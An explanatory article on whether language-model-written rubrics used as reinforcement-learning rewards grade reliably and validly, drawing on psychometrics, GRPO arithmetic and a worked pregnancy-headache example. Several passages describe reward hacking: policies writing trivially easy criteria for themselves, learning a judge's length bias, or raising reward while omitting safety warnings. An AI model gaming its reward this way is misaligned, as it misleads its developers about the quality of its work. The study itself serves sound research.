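# Validity and reliability of machine-written rubrics used as reward signals

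## How a language model's rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. AI developers have used rubrics to train language models since about 2025. A grading model checks a response against the rubric, a formula combines the verdicts into one score, and a training algorithm uses that score as a reward, making high-scoring responses more likely. In many such systems another language model writes the rubrics, because training needs a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts. A machine-written rubric is reliable if it grades consistently and valid if its score tracks the quality that people care about. Both terms come from educational and psychological testing.

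### Tasks without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses. Each response receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to favour the kinds of responses that received higher rewards. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. No such program can score an answer to a question about changing a patient's medicine, because several good answers exist and a response can get the diagnosis right but the dose dangerously wrong.

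The older approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that gives any response a single score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this takes many comparisons and that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. The score also comes without reasons. A rubric replaces the overall judgment with narrow questions that a person can read and dispute. Checking an answer against a key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

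Large developers have adopted the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided training for hard-to-verify tasks, with the policy itself as the judge. The method has also spread from written answers to agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls it a popular paradigm for agents. The grading model inspects the files an agent delivers and the changes the agent has made to its environment.

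### From prompt to reward

The recipe of Gunjal and colleagues is the model case, and most later work varies one or another of its steps. It starts from a prompt with a reference answer, taken from existing medical and scientific datasets. A rubric generator (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science, both OpenAI models) receives the two together and an instruction to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each is a sentence that a non-expert should be able to check without looking anything up, and each carries one of four labels:

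- Essential: a critical fact or safety check, without which the response is invalid.
- Important: key reasoning or completeness.
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth.
- Pitfall: a common mistake or omission specific to the prompt.

This produced about 20,000 rubrics in each field. They average 7.5 criteria, barely above the minimum the instruction allowed.

One published rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The two most heavily weighted criteria require the formula and the figure of 150, while lighter ones require the written-out calculation and the reason for correcting only in part. A response that argued well for another dose would fail the criterion requiring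 150, and whether it should fail depends on how sound the reference answer is.

During training, the policy, in this case the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to each prompt. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads each response alongside the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the judge's assessment into a reward.

In explicit aggregation the judge gives a separate verdict on every criterion, and a formula combines them:

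$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$; $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with fifteen criteria does not count for more than one with seven. The generator model labeled each criterion and proposed numerical weights, but for training Gunjal and colleagues set one weight per label by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

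In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to the same range. This method requires no weight tuning, and policies trained this way performed somewhat better in these experiments. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

Penalties need some care. If a weight is negative, the formula above can run past 1, because the negative number shrinks the denominator. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that credits a response for each fault it avoids:

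$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

For training, Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall as something to achieve, such as avoiding misinformation, and give it a positive weight. Their prompt to the rubric generator, however, asks for criteria that describe the fault itself ("Does not mention ...") and carry a weight of −1 or −2. The wording must therefore be reversed along with the sign before training. If only the sign changes, a response earns a higher reward for an omission that should lower it.

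### Why only differences count

Most of these systems update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. In the survey table that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compiled, it appears more often than any other training algorithm. An earlier standard method trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expectation. The credit of response $i$, usually called its advantage, is

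$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Positive credit makes the response more likely, negative credit less likely. In the basic form every word of a response gets the same credit, so the verdicts on single criteria, which made the rubric readable in the first place, never reach the policy. It receives one number per response.

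A criterion that every response in the group meets, or that every response fails, adds the same amount to each reward, so subtracting the group mean removes it. However important the criterion is, it has no effect on training for that group. The recipe in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) accounts for this by telling the rubric-writing model to add a criterion only if no existing one separates two responses and there is a concrete failure to catch. When rewards in a group are close together, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it turns slight differences into large credits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases. It is a problem with a noisy judge, because a single wrong verdict may account for most of the difference between rewards.

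### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "I am 30 weeks pregnant and have had a headache since this morning. Can I take ibuprofen?" A generator writes four criteria, weighted on Gunjal and colleagues' scale, with the pitfall kept as a penalty. The policy writes three responses.

Response A advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. It doesn't explain why, but it adds that a headache with blurred vision or sudden swelling needs medical attention the same day, because it can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Response B gives the same drug advice and explains how ibuprofen can harm the fetus, but doesn't mention the warning symptoms. Response C is the same as B, except that it says aspirin is an equally good choice. This is bad advice for painkilling doses this late in pregnancy.

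| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen at this stage (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains how ibuprofen can harm the fetus (Optional) | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends aspirin for the pain (Pitfall) | −0.9 | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
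| **Relative credit** | | +0.27 | +1.07 | −1.34 |

The absolute weights add up to 2.9. Response A earns 1.0 and 0.7 for the first two criteria and 0.9 for leaving aspirin out, so its reward is 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. The three rewards have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and each response's credit is calculated from its reward and these two figures. The update makes B much more likely, A slightly more likely, and C less likely.

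The first two criteria hold more than half of the total weight but contribute nothing to this result. Removing them would change the rewards to 0.75, 1.00 and 0.25 but leave the credits the same. All the learning comes from an optional explanation and a penalty. An empty response would score 0.31 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

### Where the criteria come from

A generator given only the prompt has to write the rubric from what it learned in training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this method, which needs no reference answers or preference labels, and adds small programs for the constraints that code can check. The method is the cheapest option and the easiest to apply to new prompts. Its weakness is that the rubric will omit anything about pregnancy and headaches that the generator hasn't learned.

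A good reference answer fills some of that gap. Gunjal and colleagues use one in place of expert supervision, and they tell the generator that it is ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive". A generator can still turn incidental details of one good answer into requirements for every answer, as may have happened with the figure of 150 milliequivalents.

Criteria can also come from comparing responses. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show the generator a prompt with a better and a worse response, or with a longer ranked list, and ask what distinguishes them. The resulting criteria are either hard rules, which restate explicit demands of the prompt (for instance, that a character sketch run to fewer than two paragraphs), or principles, which name more general qualities such as originality. The same model then uses the rubric to pick the better response in each pair. Liu and colleagues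 discard any rubric that leads to the right choice in fewer than half of the pairs, and for the remaining rubrics they keep only the pairs judged correctly. This threshold is lenient for a long list, since random guessing would get half the pairs right on average. Finally, they train a smaller model on the remaining rubrics to write new ones from the prompt alone.

Contrastive criteria should separate responses, as GRPO requires, but they also reflect whatever preference produced the ranking they are based on. For the scientific and medical prompts in OpenRubrics, open-source reward models ranked the responses, so "better" means better according to those models. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a DeepSeek model is given seven responses ordered from best to worst and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stay fixed throughout training.

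The policy can also write the rubric itself. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), it writes one just before answering, and part of its reward depends on meeting its own criteria. The paper acknowledges that this gives the policy an incentive to write trivially easy criteria.

Many studies compare machine-written rubrics with the expert-written ones in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also use HealthBench to test models trained on either kind of rubric.

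### Two ways for the reward to be wrong

A judge error can reverse a training update even when the criterion is sound. In the headache example, if response C had recommended Disprin, a British brand of aspirin, and the judge had not recognised the name, C would have escaped the penalty and scored 1.00, level with B. Response A, still at 0.90, would then be the worst of the group. Its credit would fall to −1.41, while B and C would receive +0.71 each. Training would therefore promote C's harmful advice and suppress A's sound answer.

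A judge that never errs would reproduce the table for the original three responses, with B well ahead of A. Many clinicians would surely put A first, because it alone mentions the symptoms that could make this headache an emergency. No criterion covers that warning, so no judge can reward it. Adding the warning as an Essential criterion with weight 1.0 changes the rewards to 0.92, 0.74 and 0.51, and gives A a credit of +1.17 and B a credit of +0.10. The original fault was rubric error, which includes missing, irrelevant, badly worded and badly weighted criteria.

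A stronger judge can fix errors in judging but not errors in the rubric, so it matters in practice which kind has occurred. Mahmoud and colleagues call the two kinds verifier failure and rubric-design limitations, and they built a way to tell them apart. To find judge error, they regrade the same responses on the same rubrics with three stronger models from different companies, and look for criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger models reject. To find rubric error, they compare strong judges that use the rubric with strong judges that rate the responses without one. Neither comparison is definitive, because the three models can share a mistake and a judge without a rubric has its own biases. The two kinds of error are also not always clearly distinct. For example, someone could fairly say that the aspirin criterion should have listed brand names.

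Three questions apply to any rubric reward. The first is whether the grading is consistent, meaning that the judge would reach the same verdict on Disprin on a second reading and the generator would write the same four criteria if run twice. The second is whether the score measures the right thing, which for this prompt means whether an obstetrician would rank the three responses as the rubric does. The third is whether the score still measures the right thing during training, which repeats the comparison over thousands of prompts while the policy changes in response. Under the original rubric, a sentence on fetal harm adds to the reward and a warning about pre-eclampsia adds nothing, so training on many rubrics with that gap can teach a policy to mention fetal harm without rewarding it for keeping the warning.

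## What measurement theory asks of a rubric

Psychologists and educational testers have studied reliability and validity for more than a century, mostly to find out how well one examiner's mark can replace another's and what conclusions about a student a mark supports. Most of their tools also apply to rubric rewards, although training puts a score under more optimization pressure than most school tests face.

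### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges return the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both judges pass most items. Suppose two judges check the same 100 responses against one criterion. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, each passing five that the other fails. They agree on 90% of the responses. However, each judge passes 90 of the 100, and two judges who passed responses at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

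Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the judges had both passed 45 responses, both failed 45 and disagreed on the same 10, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from criteria with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, which some statisticians consider a flaw. For a rubric reward, this sensitivity to pass rates is useful. When nearly every response passes a criterion, only the rare failures create differences between responses, and the policy learns only from such differences. In the first example, the judges agree on 90% of responses,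 but the second judge fails just five of the ten that the first judge fails.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreement. If the first judge had been the lenient one in all ten splits, the disagreement would be a consistent bias instead of scattered error, but kappa would rise slightly, to 0.46. On scales with several levels, plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and its quadratic form penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of the distance between the scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with language models, uses plain kappa for yes/no criteria and unordered categories, and the quadratic form for ordered scales.

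Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. It averages, over all responses, the share of judge pairs that agree, and it estimates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts, so different responses can have different judges. One number for a whole panel can hide a single erratic member. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It accepts any number of judges, missing verdicts, and categories, ranks or numbers, which makes it the most flexible of these coefficients.

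None of them shows who is right. Two judges who both fail to recognise Disprin as aspirin agree perfectly about response C.

### How much averaging helps

When judges give numerical scores, the usual reliability coefficient is the intraclass correlation. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between the responses, rather than from differences between judges or noise. It has several versions, so the number is hard to interpret if a study doesn't name the one it used. Suppose one judge gives three responses 4, 6 and 8, and another gives them 2, 4 and 6. The consistency version is perfect, because the judges space the responses identically. The absolute-agreement version is lower, because the second judge scores every response two points lower. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes a judge's uniform harshness as long as the same judge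 grades the whole group. In that case, consistency is the right version. If two judges split the group, subtracting the mean would not remove the difference in their harshness.

Researchers also distinguish the reliability of a single verdict from that of an average. The Spearman–Brown formula connects them:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one verdict and $\rho_k$ that of the mean of $k$ verdicts. If a single verdict has an intraclass correlation of 0.3, which is poor, the mean of 5 verdicts reaches 0.68 and the mean of 10 reaches 0.81. Getting to 0.90 would take 21. The formula assumes that every verdict is equally good and that their errors are independent. Whatever the verdicts have in common, including a shared mistake, it counts as signal.

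Another measure, internal consistency, is how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another. Testers often report it as reliability, but it isn't necessarily a virtue in a rubric. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". High correlations between items count in a test's favour only if the theory of the trait predicts them. For example, there is no reason to expect that responses about headaches in pregnancy that get the drug right will also mention blurred vision. If a rubric's criteria always agreed with one another, they would probably be checking the same thing.

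### Splitting error among its sources

Each of these coefficients handles one source of inconsistency at a time. A grader's score can change when someone rewords the instructions, uses a different judge model or reruns the same judge. Generalizability theory separates these sources. The researcher decides which conditions count as interchangeable, collects scores under combinations of them, and estimates how much variance comes from each source and from their interactions.

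Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through the method for language models that grade requests written by learners of English. The data are simulated, with error sizes chosen in advance, so they illustrate the method and say nothing about how any real model behaves. Three models grade 120 responses under four wordings of the same rubric, five times each, for 7,200 ratings. The error in a response's relative standing is

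$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

The letter $p$ stands for responses, $q$ for prompt wordings, $m$ for models and $r$ for repeated runs, and each $n$ is the number averaged over. For example, $\sigma^2_{pm}$ measures how much models disagree about which responses are better, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variation from run to run. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between responses divided by the sum of that variance and $\sigma^2_\delta$.

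In the simulation, repeated runs of the same model with the same wording agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is 0.74. Alpha is higher because every rerun repeats the preferences of that model and wording, which alpha counts as signal. Running the same setup five times raises the coefficient to 0.78, while running three models once each raises it to 0.87 with fewer calls. Lowering a model's sampling temperature, which makes its output less random, improves agreement between runs but doesn't reduce the variation between models or between wordings.

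A developer who trains with one particular judge may not need its scores to generalize to others. The theory then allows the developer to treat the models as fixed, so their disagreements no longer count as error. For one rating from each model under each wording, this raises Kishore's coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. But the scores then describe only how these three models rate a response, which is rarely what the developer wants to know.

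Kishore holds a rubric's criteria constant, so a rewording that adds a criterion makes a different instrument, not another version of the same one. With machine-written rubrics, the criteria themselves can vary. A rubric generator run twice on the headache prompt may well produce two different lists, and training uses whichever one came out. The variation between lists is therefore a source of error, and measuring it requires several rubrics per prompt, because regrading responses on one fixed rubric cannot reveal it.

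Every coefficient of this kind also depends on how much the responses vary. Answers in a GRPO group tend to be more alike than those in the mixed collections researchers usually use to test judges. If the variance between responses in Kishore's simulation were a quarter as large, with errors the same size, the coefficient for a single rating would fall from 0.74 to 0.41. A judge that reliably tells good models from bad ones may therefore do little better than chance when comparing answers within a training group.

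### What a score is evidence of

In the 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association decided what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. It distinguished several kinds of validity, which Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part, described in their paper. Content validity means that the items fairly sample everything the test is supposed to cover. Criterion-oriented validity means that scores correlate with an outside standard, measured at the same time or later. (Here "criterion" means the outside standard, not a rubric item.) A developer could check the headache rubric's content against clinical guidelines and its scores against physicians' ratings of the same answers.

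Both procedures work only if people already accept a definition of the subject matter as complete or a standard as trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for cases where neither exists. A construct is an attribute that people assume lies behind performance, such as anxiety or, here, the quality of medical advice. To validate a test as a measure of a construct, researchers state what else should be true if the test does measure it, and then check. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network.

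Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an examination. That alone doesn't make it a test of anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. The case for anxiety is stronger if scores also correlate 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and if patients with anxiety disorders score highest. It is stronger still if scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition a less likely explanation. For the headache rubric, the corresponding expectations might be that scores rise with physicians' ratings, that deleting the warning about pre-eclampsia lowers the score, and that adding polite filler doesn't change it.

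This view also gives expert judgment less authority as a standard. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity may be no better a sample of the trait than the test it is supposed to validate. An instrument can even become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot, but thermometers gave more consistent melting points than touch did, and physicists now use them to correct the sense of touch. A machine-written rubric could in principle become a better measure than the judgment of the physicians who first approved it. Disagreement with the physicians would not by itself be evidence of this, but regularities that appear more clearly in the rubric's scores than in the physicians' ratings would be.

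### Messick's two threats

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a researcher at Educational Testing Service (ETS), called the division into kinds of validity fragmented and incomplete because it left out the value judgments that scores carry and the social consequences of using them. He treated validity as one overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity belongs to what a score means in a given use, rather than permanently to the test. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly, also tie validity to the proposed uses of a test. ETS guidelines likewise call an assessment valid for its intended purpose if the inferences from its scores are appropriate, meaningful, useful and supported by evidence.

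Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out something important. The headache rubric has this problem because no criterion covers the warning symptoms. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also reflect something unrelated to the quality being measured. It can make scores too low, as when a mathematics test requires difficult reading. The criterion that required exactly 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate may likewise lower the score of a well-argued answer with a different dose. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make scores too high, when extraneous clues let people succeed without the ability being tested.

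These threats can come from either the rubric or the judge. An irrelevant criterion adds irrelevant variance, but so does a judge that favours long answers, even when the rubric is flawless. Messick describes this contamination as "excess reliable variance". It is reliable because a judge that always favours length will favour it again on the next reading, so the bias raises the reliability coefficients. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings. The combined scores of the three models still correlated 0.88 with the average of three human raters and passed the conventional tests of agreement, but they included an extra 0.23 points on a six-level scale for each standard deviation of length. Only a regression of the gap between model and human scores on length revealed the bias. A simple correlation between score and length would not have been enough, because the human scores in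 these data also rose with length.

Messick breaks the overall judgment down into six aspects, which can serve as a checklist for a rubric reward.

| Aspect | Question for the headache rubric |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the criteria cover what a good answer needs, in proportion to its importance? |
| Substantive | Do responses earn credit through medical knowledge, or can a stock sentence do it? |
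| Structural | Should good points be able to make up for dangerous advice? |
| Generalizability | Would the scores hold for other judges, occasions and similar prompts? |
| External | Do scores follow physicians' ratings and ignore irrelevant features? |
| Consequential | What does a policy trained on this rubric learn to do? |

A weighted sum makes a structural assumption that is easy to overlook. In Messick's example, a test places students in a calculus course or in remedial algebra. Adding up the points assumes that strength in some algebra skills should compensate for weakness in others, and that assumption needs testing. An alternative is to set a minimum for each essential skill. Response C recommended aspirin in late pregnancy and still earned 0.69 out of 1. That may be acceptable if C only has to score below A and B, but it would be a serious fault in a group where the other responses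 were harmless but worse written.

The consequential aspect is the controversial one, because some specialists think that adding social consequences overloads the concept of validity. Messick replies that values were always part of what scores mean. He counts bad consequences against validity only when they come from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, and treats the rest as a matter for policy. The objection has some force for an examination, which is supposed to describe students without changing them, but much less for a reward, whose purpose is to change the model it scores.

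### Putting a number on content

Content validity usually rests on expert opinion. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to quantify it, which Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, describe. A panel of experts rates each item of a test as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio is

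$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ the number who chose "essential". It runs from −1, when nobody does, through 0, when exactly half do, to 1. If eight of ten obstetricians call a criterion essential, its ratio is 0.6.

Lawshe also published a table of the minimum ratios needed to rule out chance at the 5% level. Small panels have to be nearly unanimous. A panel of seven needs all seven experts to say "essential", a panel of eight needs seven, and a panel of nine needs eight. These are the smallest majorities that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if each expert were as likely as not to say "essential". Wilson and colleagues suspect an error in the table because the required ratio rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine instead of falling as the panel grows, but the rise occurs because votes come in whole numbers.

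A more serious limitation is that the experts vote only on the items in front of them, so the ratio can expose an irrelevant criterion but not a missing one. All ten obstetricians could approve every criterion in the headache rubric without voting on pre-eclampsia, unless someone also asked them what was missing. The ratio also assumes that the experts judge independently. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds signals of rubric quality on the ratio, but fills the panel with five expert personas that a language model invents for each task. Five personas played by one model may share its blind spots, and the table of chance values doesn't account for that.

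### What schools learned about rubrics

Teachers adopted rubrics because their marks varied so much without them. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes two early studies of this variation. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had 142 teachers mark the same two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. In a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked the same work twice, eleven weeks apart. On most of the assignments, only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times.

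Rubrics have reduced this variation but not removed it. According to Jönsson and Balan, a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that most rubric-based assessments fell short of the accepted threshold for reliability. A later review by Susan Brookhart and Fei Chen was more favourable, provided that the criteria and level descriptions are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) also identifies clear and appropriate language as a central concern in studies of validity.

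Rubric scoring can be analytic, with a separate judgment for each criterion, or holistic, with one overall mark. According to guidance from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), analytic rubrics are often more accurate for assessing individuals, while holistic ones are easier and cheaper for assessing whole populations. A training reward assesses an individual response, so this advice favours analytic scoring. But in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a single overall rating made with the rubric in view produced slightly better policies than scoring each criterion separately.

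In a related study, Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading four twelve-year-olds, each of whom had written four texts in English as a foreign language. One group graded each text as it came in and then gave a final grade, while the other saw all the texts at the end and gave only a final grade. Agreement on final grades was 66% in the first group (kappa 0.60) and 46% in the second (kappa 0.41). The study was small, and it divided the grading by assignment, whereas a rubric divides it by criterion. The rank correlations, which are more relevant to rewards, were 0.97 and 0.94. Teachers in both groups put the students in nearly the same order and differed mostly in how high a grade to give, which a method that uses only relative scores would largely ignore. However, four students of clearly different ability are much easier to rank than sixteen similar answers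 from one model.

Another rule is that each criterion should cover only one thing. If a criterion said "advises against ibuprofen and explains the risk to the fetus", response A would meet half of it, and one careful judge would pass A while another would fail it. Even when criteria are separate, a good impression on one tends to raise a rater's marks on the rest, which testers call the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch try to prevent this in language models by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that it doesn't see its earlier verdicts.

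Criteria should also describe something a rater can observe. Judges may each apply their own standard to "shows appropriate concern for the patient", but they can check directly whether a response "tells the patient to seek care the same day if her vision blurs". Educators usually also describe what work looks like at several levels of quality, most often three to five. Many rubrics for language models consist of yes/no items, which educators would call a checklist. These items are simpler to judge, but under the headache rubric a vague half-sentence about harm to the baby gets the same credit as a precise account.

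Too much emphasis on observable criteria narrows the construct being measured. Jönsson and Balan describe a trade-off in grading generally, where uniform evidence yields consistent marks but captures only a fraction of a student's ability, while richer evidence is harder to grade consistently. If a rubric generator must write criteria that a non-expert can check, those criteria will tend to cover what is easy to check.

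Rater training has only a rough counterpart in machine grading. Human raters practise on sample papers with agreed marks and discuss their disagreements. A developer can put graded examples in the judge's prompt, as Autorubric allows, or fine-tune the judge on expert verdicts. Item response models, which estimate how severe each rater is, can then help correct the remaining bias.

### From grading to training

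Human panels are valuable largely because their members differ. A second examiner has read other books and has other prejudices, so when the two agree, their agreement is less likely to come from one examiner's idiosyncrasy. Repeated verdicts from one model don't offer this assurance, because they share the same biases. Suppose that 20% of the variance in a single verdict reflects the quality of the response, 10% reflects a stable preference for length that is unrelated to quality, and 70% is noise. The reliability is 0.3, as in the earlier example. Averaging ten verdicts cuts the noise to a tenth and raises reliability to 0.81. But length now accounts for 27% of the variance, up from 10%, and quality accounts for 54%. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts, length would account for a third of the variance. Using several different models helps to the extent that their preferences differ,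 and models with overlapping training data may share many preferences.

Random and systematic errors also affect training differently. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts, so they slow learning but tend to cancel over thousands of updates. A stable bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time, so the policy learns the bias even when the rewards are reliable.

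Responses also change during training, and a validity study can only use responses that already exist. Suppose 100 answers to the headache question come from the untrained policy. Of the 40 that explain the harm to the fetus, 36 also mention the warning symptoms, because thorough answers tend to include both. Of the other 60, only 6 mention them. The criterion about fetal harm then matches the presence of the warning in 90 of the 100 answers, and an evaluator might reasonably accept it as a stand-in. Training rewards the explanation, and soon all 100 answers contain it. If only 42 still mention the warning symptoms, the criterion now matches in 42 answers. The match gets worse because training selected for the explanation but not the warning, even though the criterion's wording is the same and the judge has made no mistakes.

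Education has a milder version of this problem. In *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, Ellison reports the criticism that rubrics encourage students to comply strategically with the stated criteria. There is little evidence that students do this. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and called for empirical tests. Students also have other reasons to learn and never see most of the marking. In rubric training, the reward is the only objective, and the algorithm reinforces whatever raised it.

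On Messick's account, therefore, evidence that a rubric ranks finished responses well supports using it for ranking, but using it as a training target needs its own evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe a suitable check, which the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen proposed for pupils coached for intelligence tests. If coaching raises the scores and the pupils also do better in school, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, it was a poor measure. The equivalent for a rubric reward is to train a policy on the rubric and then have people or instruments that played no part in the training assess its new answers. The headache rubric would pass if obstetricians preferred those answers to the old ones, and fail if the reward had gone up while the warning about blurred vision became no more common.

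## Do repeated gradings agree?

A rubric reward can change when the generator writes the rubric again, when a different judge model applies it, or when the same judge applies it a second time. Researchers have mostly measured the last, because it only requires extra calls to the judge. But in the clearest comparison so far, rewriting the rubric changed scores about four times as much as grading again with the old one.

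### Writing the rubric again

That comparison comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported problems in Python projects and automatic tests check the result. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored each unrepaired project and wrote a rubric of weighted yes/no criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read the proposed fixes and decided which criteria they met. Gerek and colleagues repeated each step separately. GPT-5.4 graded 400 fixes, four per task, five times against unchanged rubrics, and Claude wrote three independent rubrics for every task.

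| | Same rubric, new verdicts | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of a task's four fixes (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.96 means that 2% of pairs switch order, and a tau of 0.74 means that 13% do. The four fixes were also easier to rank than most because they were the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions plus the project's own fix. A GRPO group contains similar answers from one model, so a new rubric would probably reorder it more often.

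On these figures, averaging five verdicts per criterion would remove only about 5% of the variance in a fix's score, while averaging the scores from three rubrics would remove about two-thirds. Some of that variance is harmless in training, because differences in strictness that affect a whole group equally cancel out in GRPO, but changes in how the fixes rank still affect training.

Averages over many tasks hide most of this instability. Gerek and colleagues also found that a fix that passes the tests outscored one that fails them between 82% and 84% of the time with each of the three sets of rubrics. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), accuracy on four benchmarks had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across five complete reruns of a rubric-writing process, each with different preference data. Training averages over thousands of prompts, so chance differences between rubrics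 partly cancel. But a prompt usually keeps its rubric throughout training, so a policy that goes through the data eight times is exposed to each rubric's peculiarities eight times.

Sometimes even the overall results change when a model writes more than one rubric for the same environment. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-written rubrics as rewards, first evaluated rubric-writing models on a single rubric per test environment. With three rubrics sampled for each of the harder environments, the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the main measure each fell by about 15 percentage points, and the small gap between the two models was no longer reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics per environment, and in 27 of 45 environments the verdict depended on which rubric was used.

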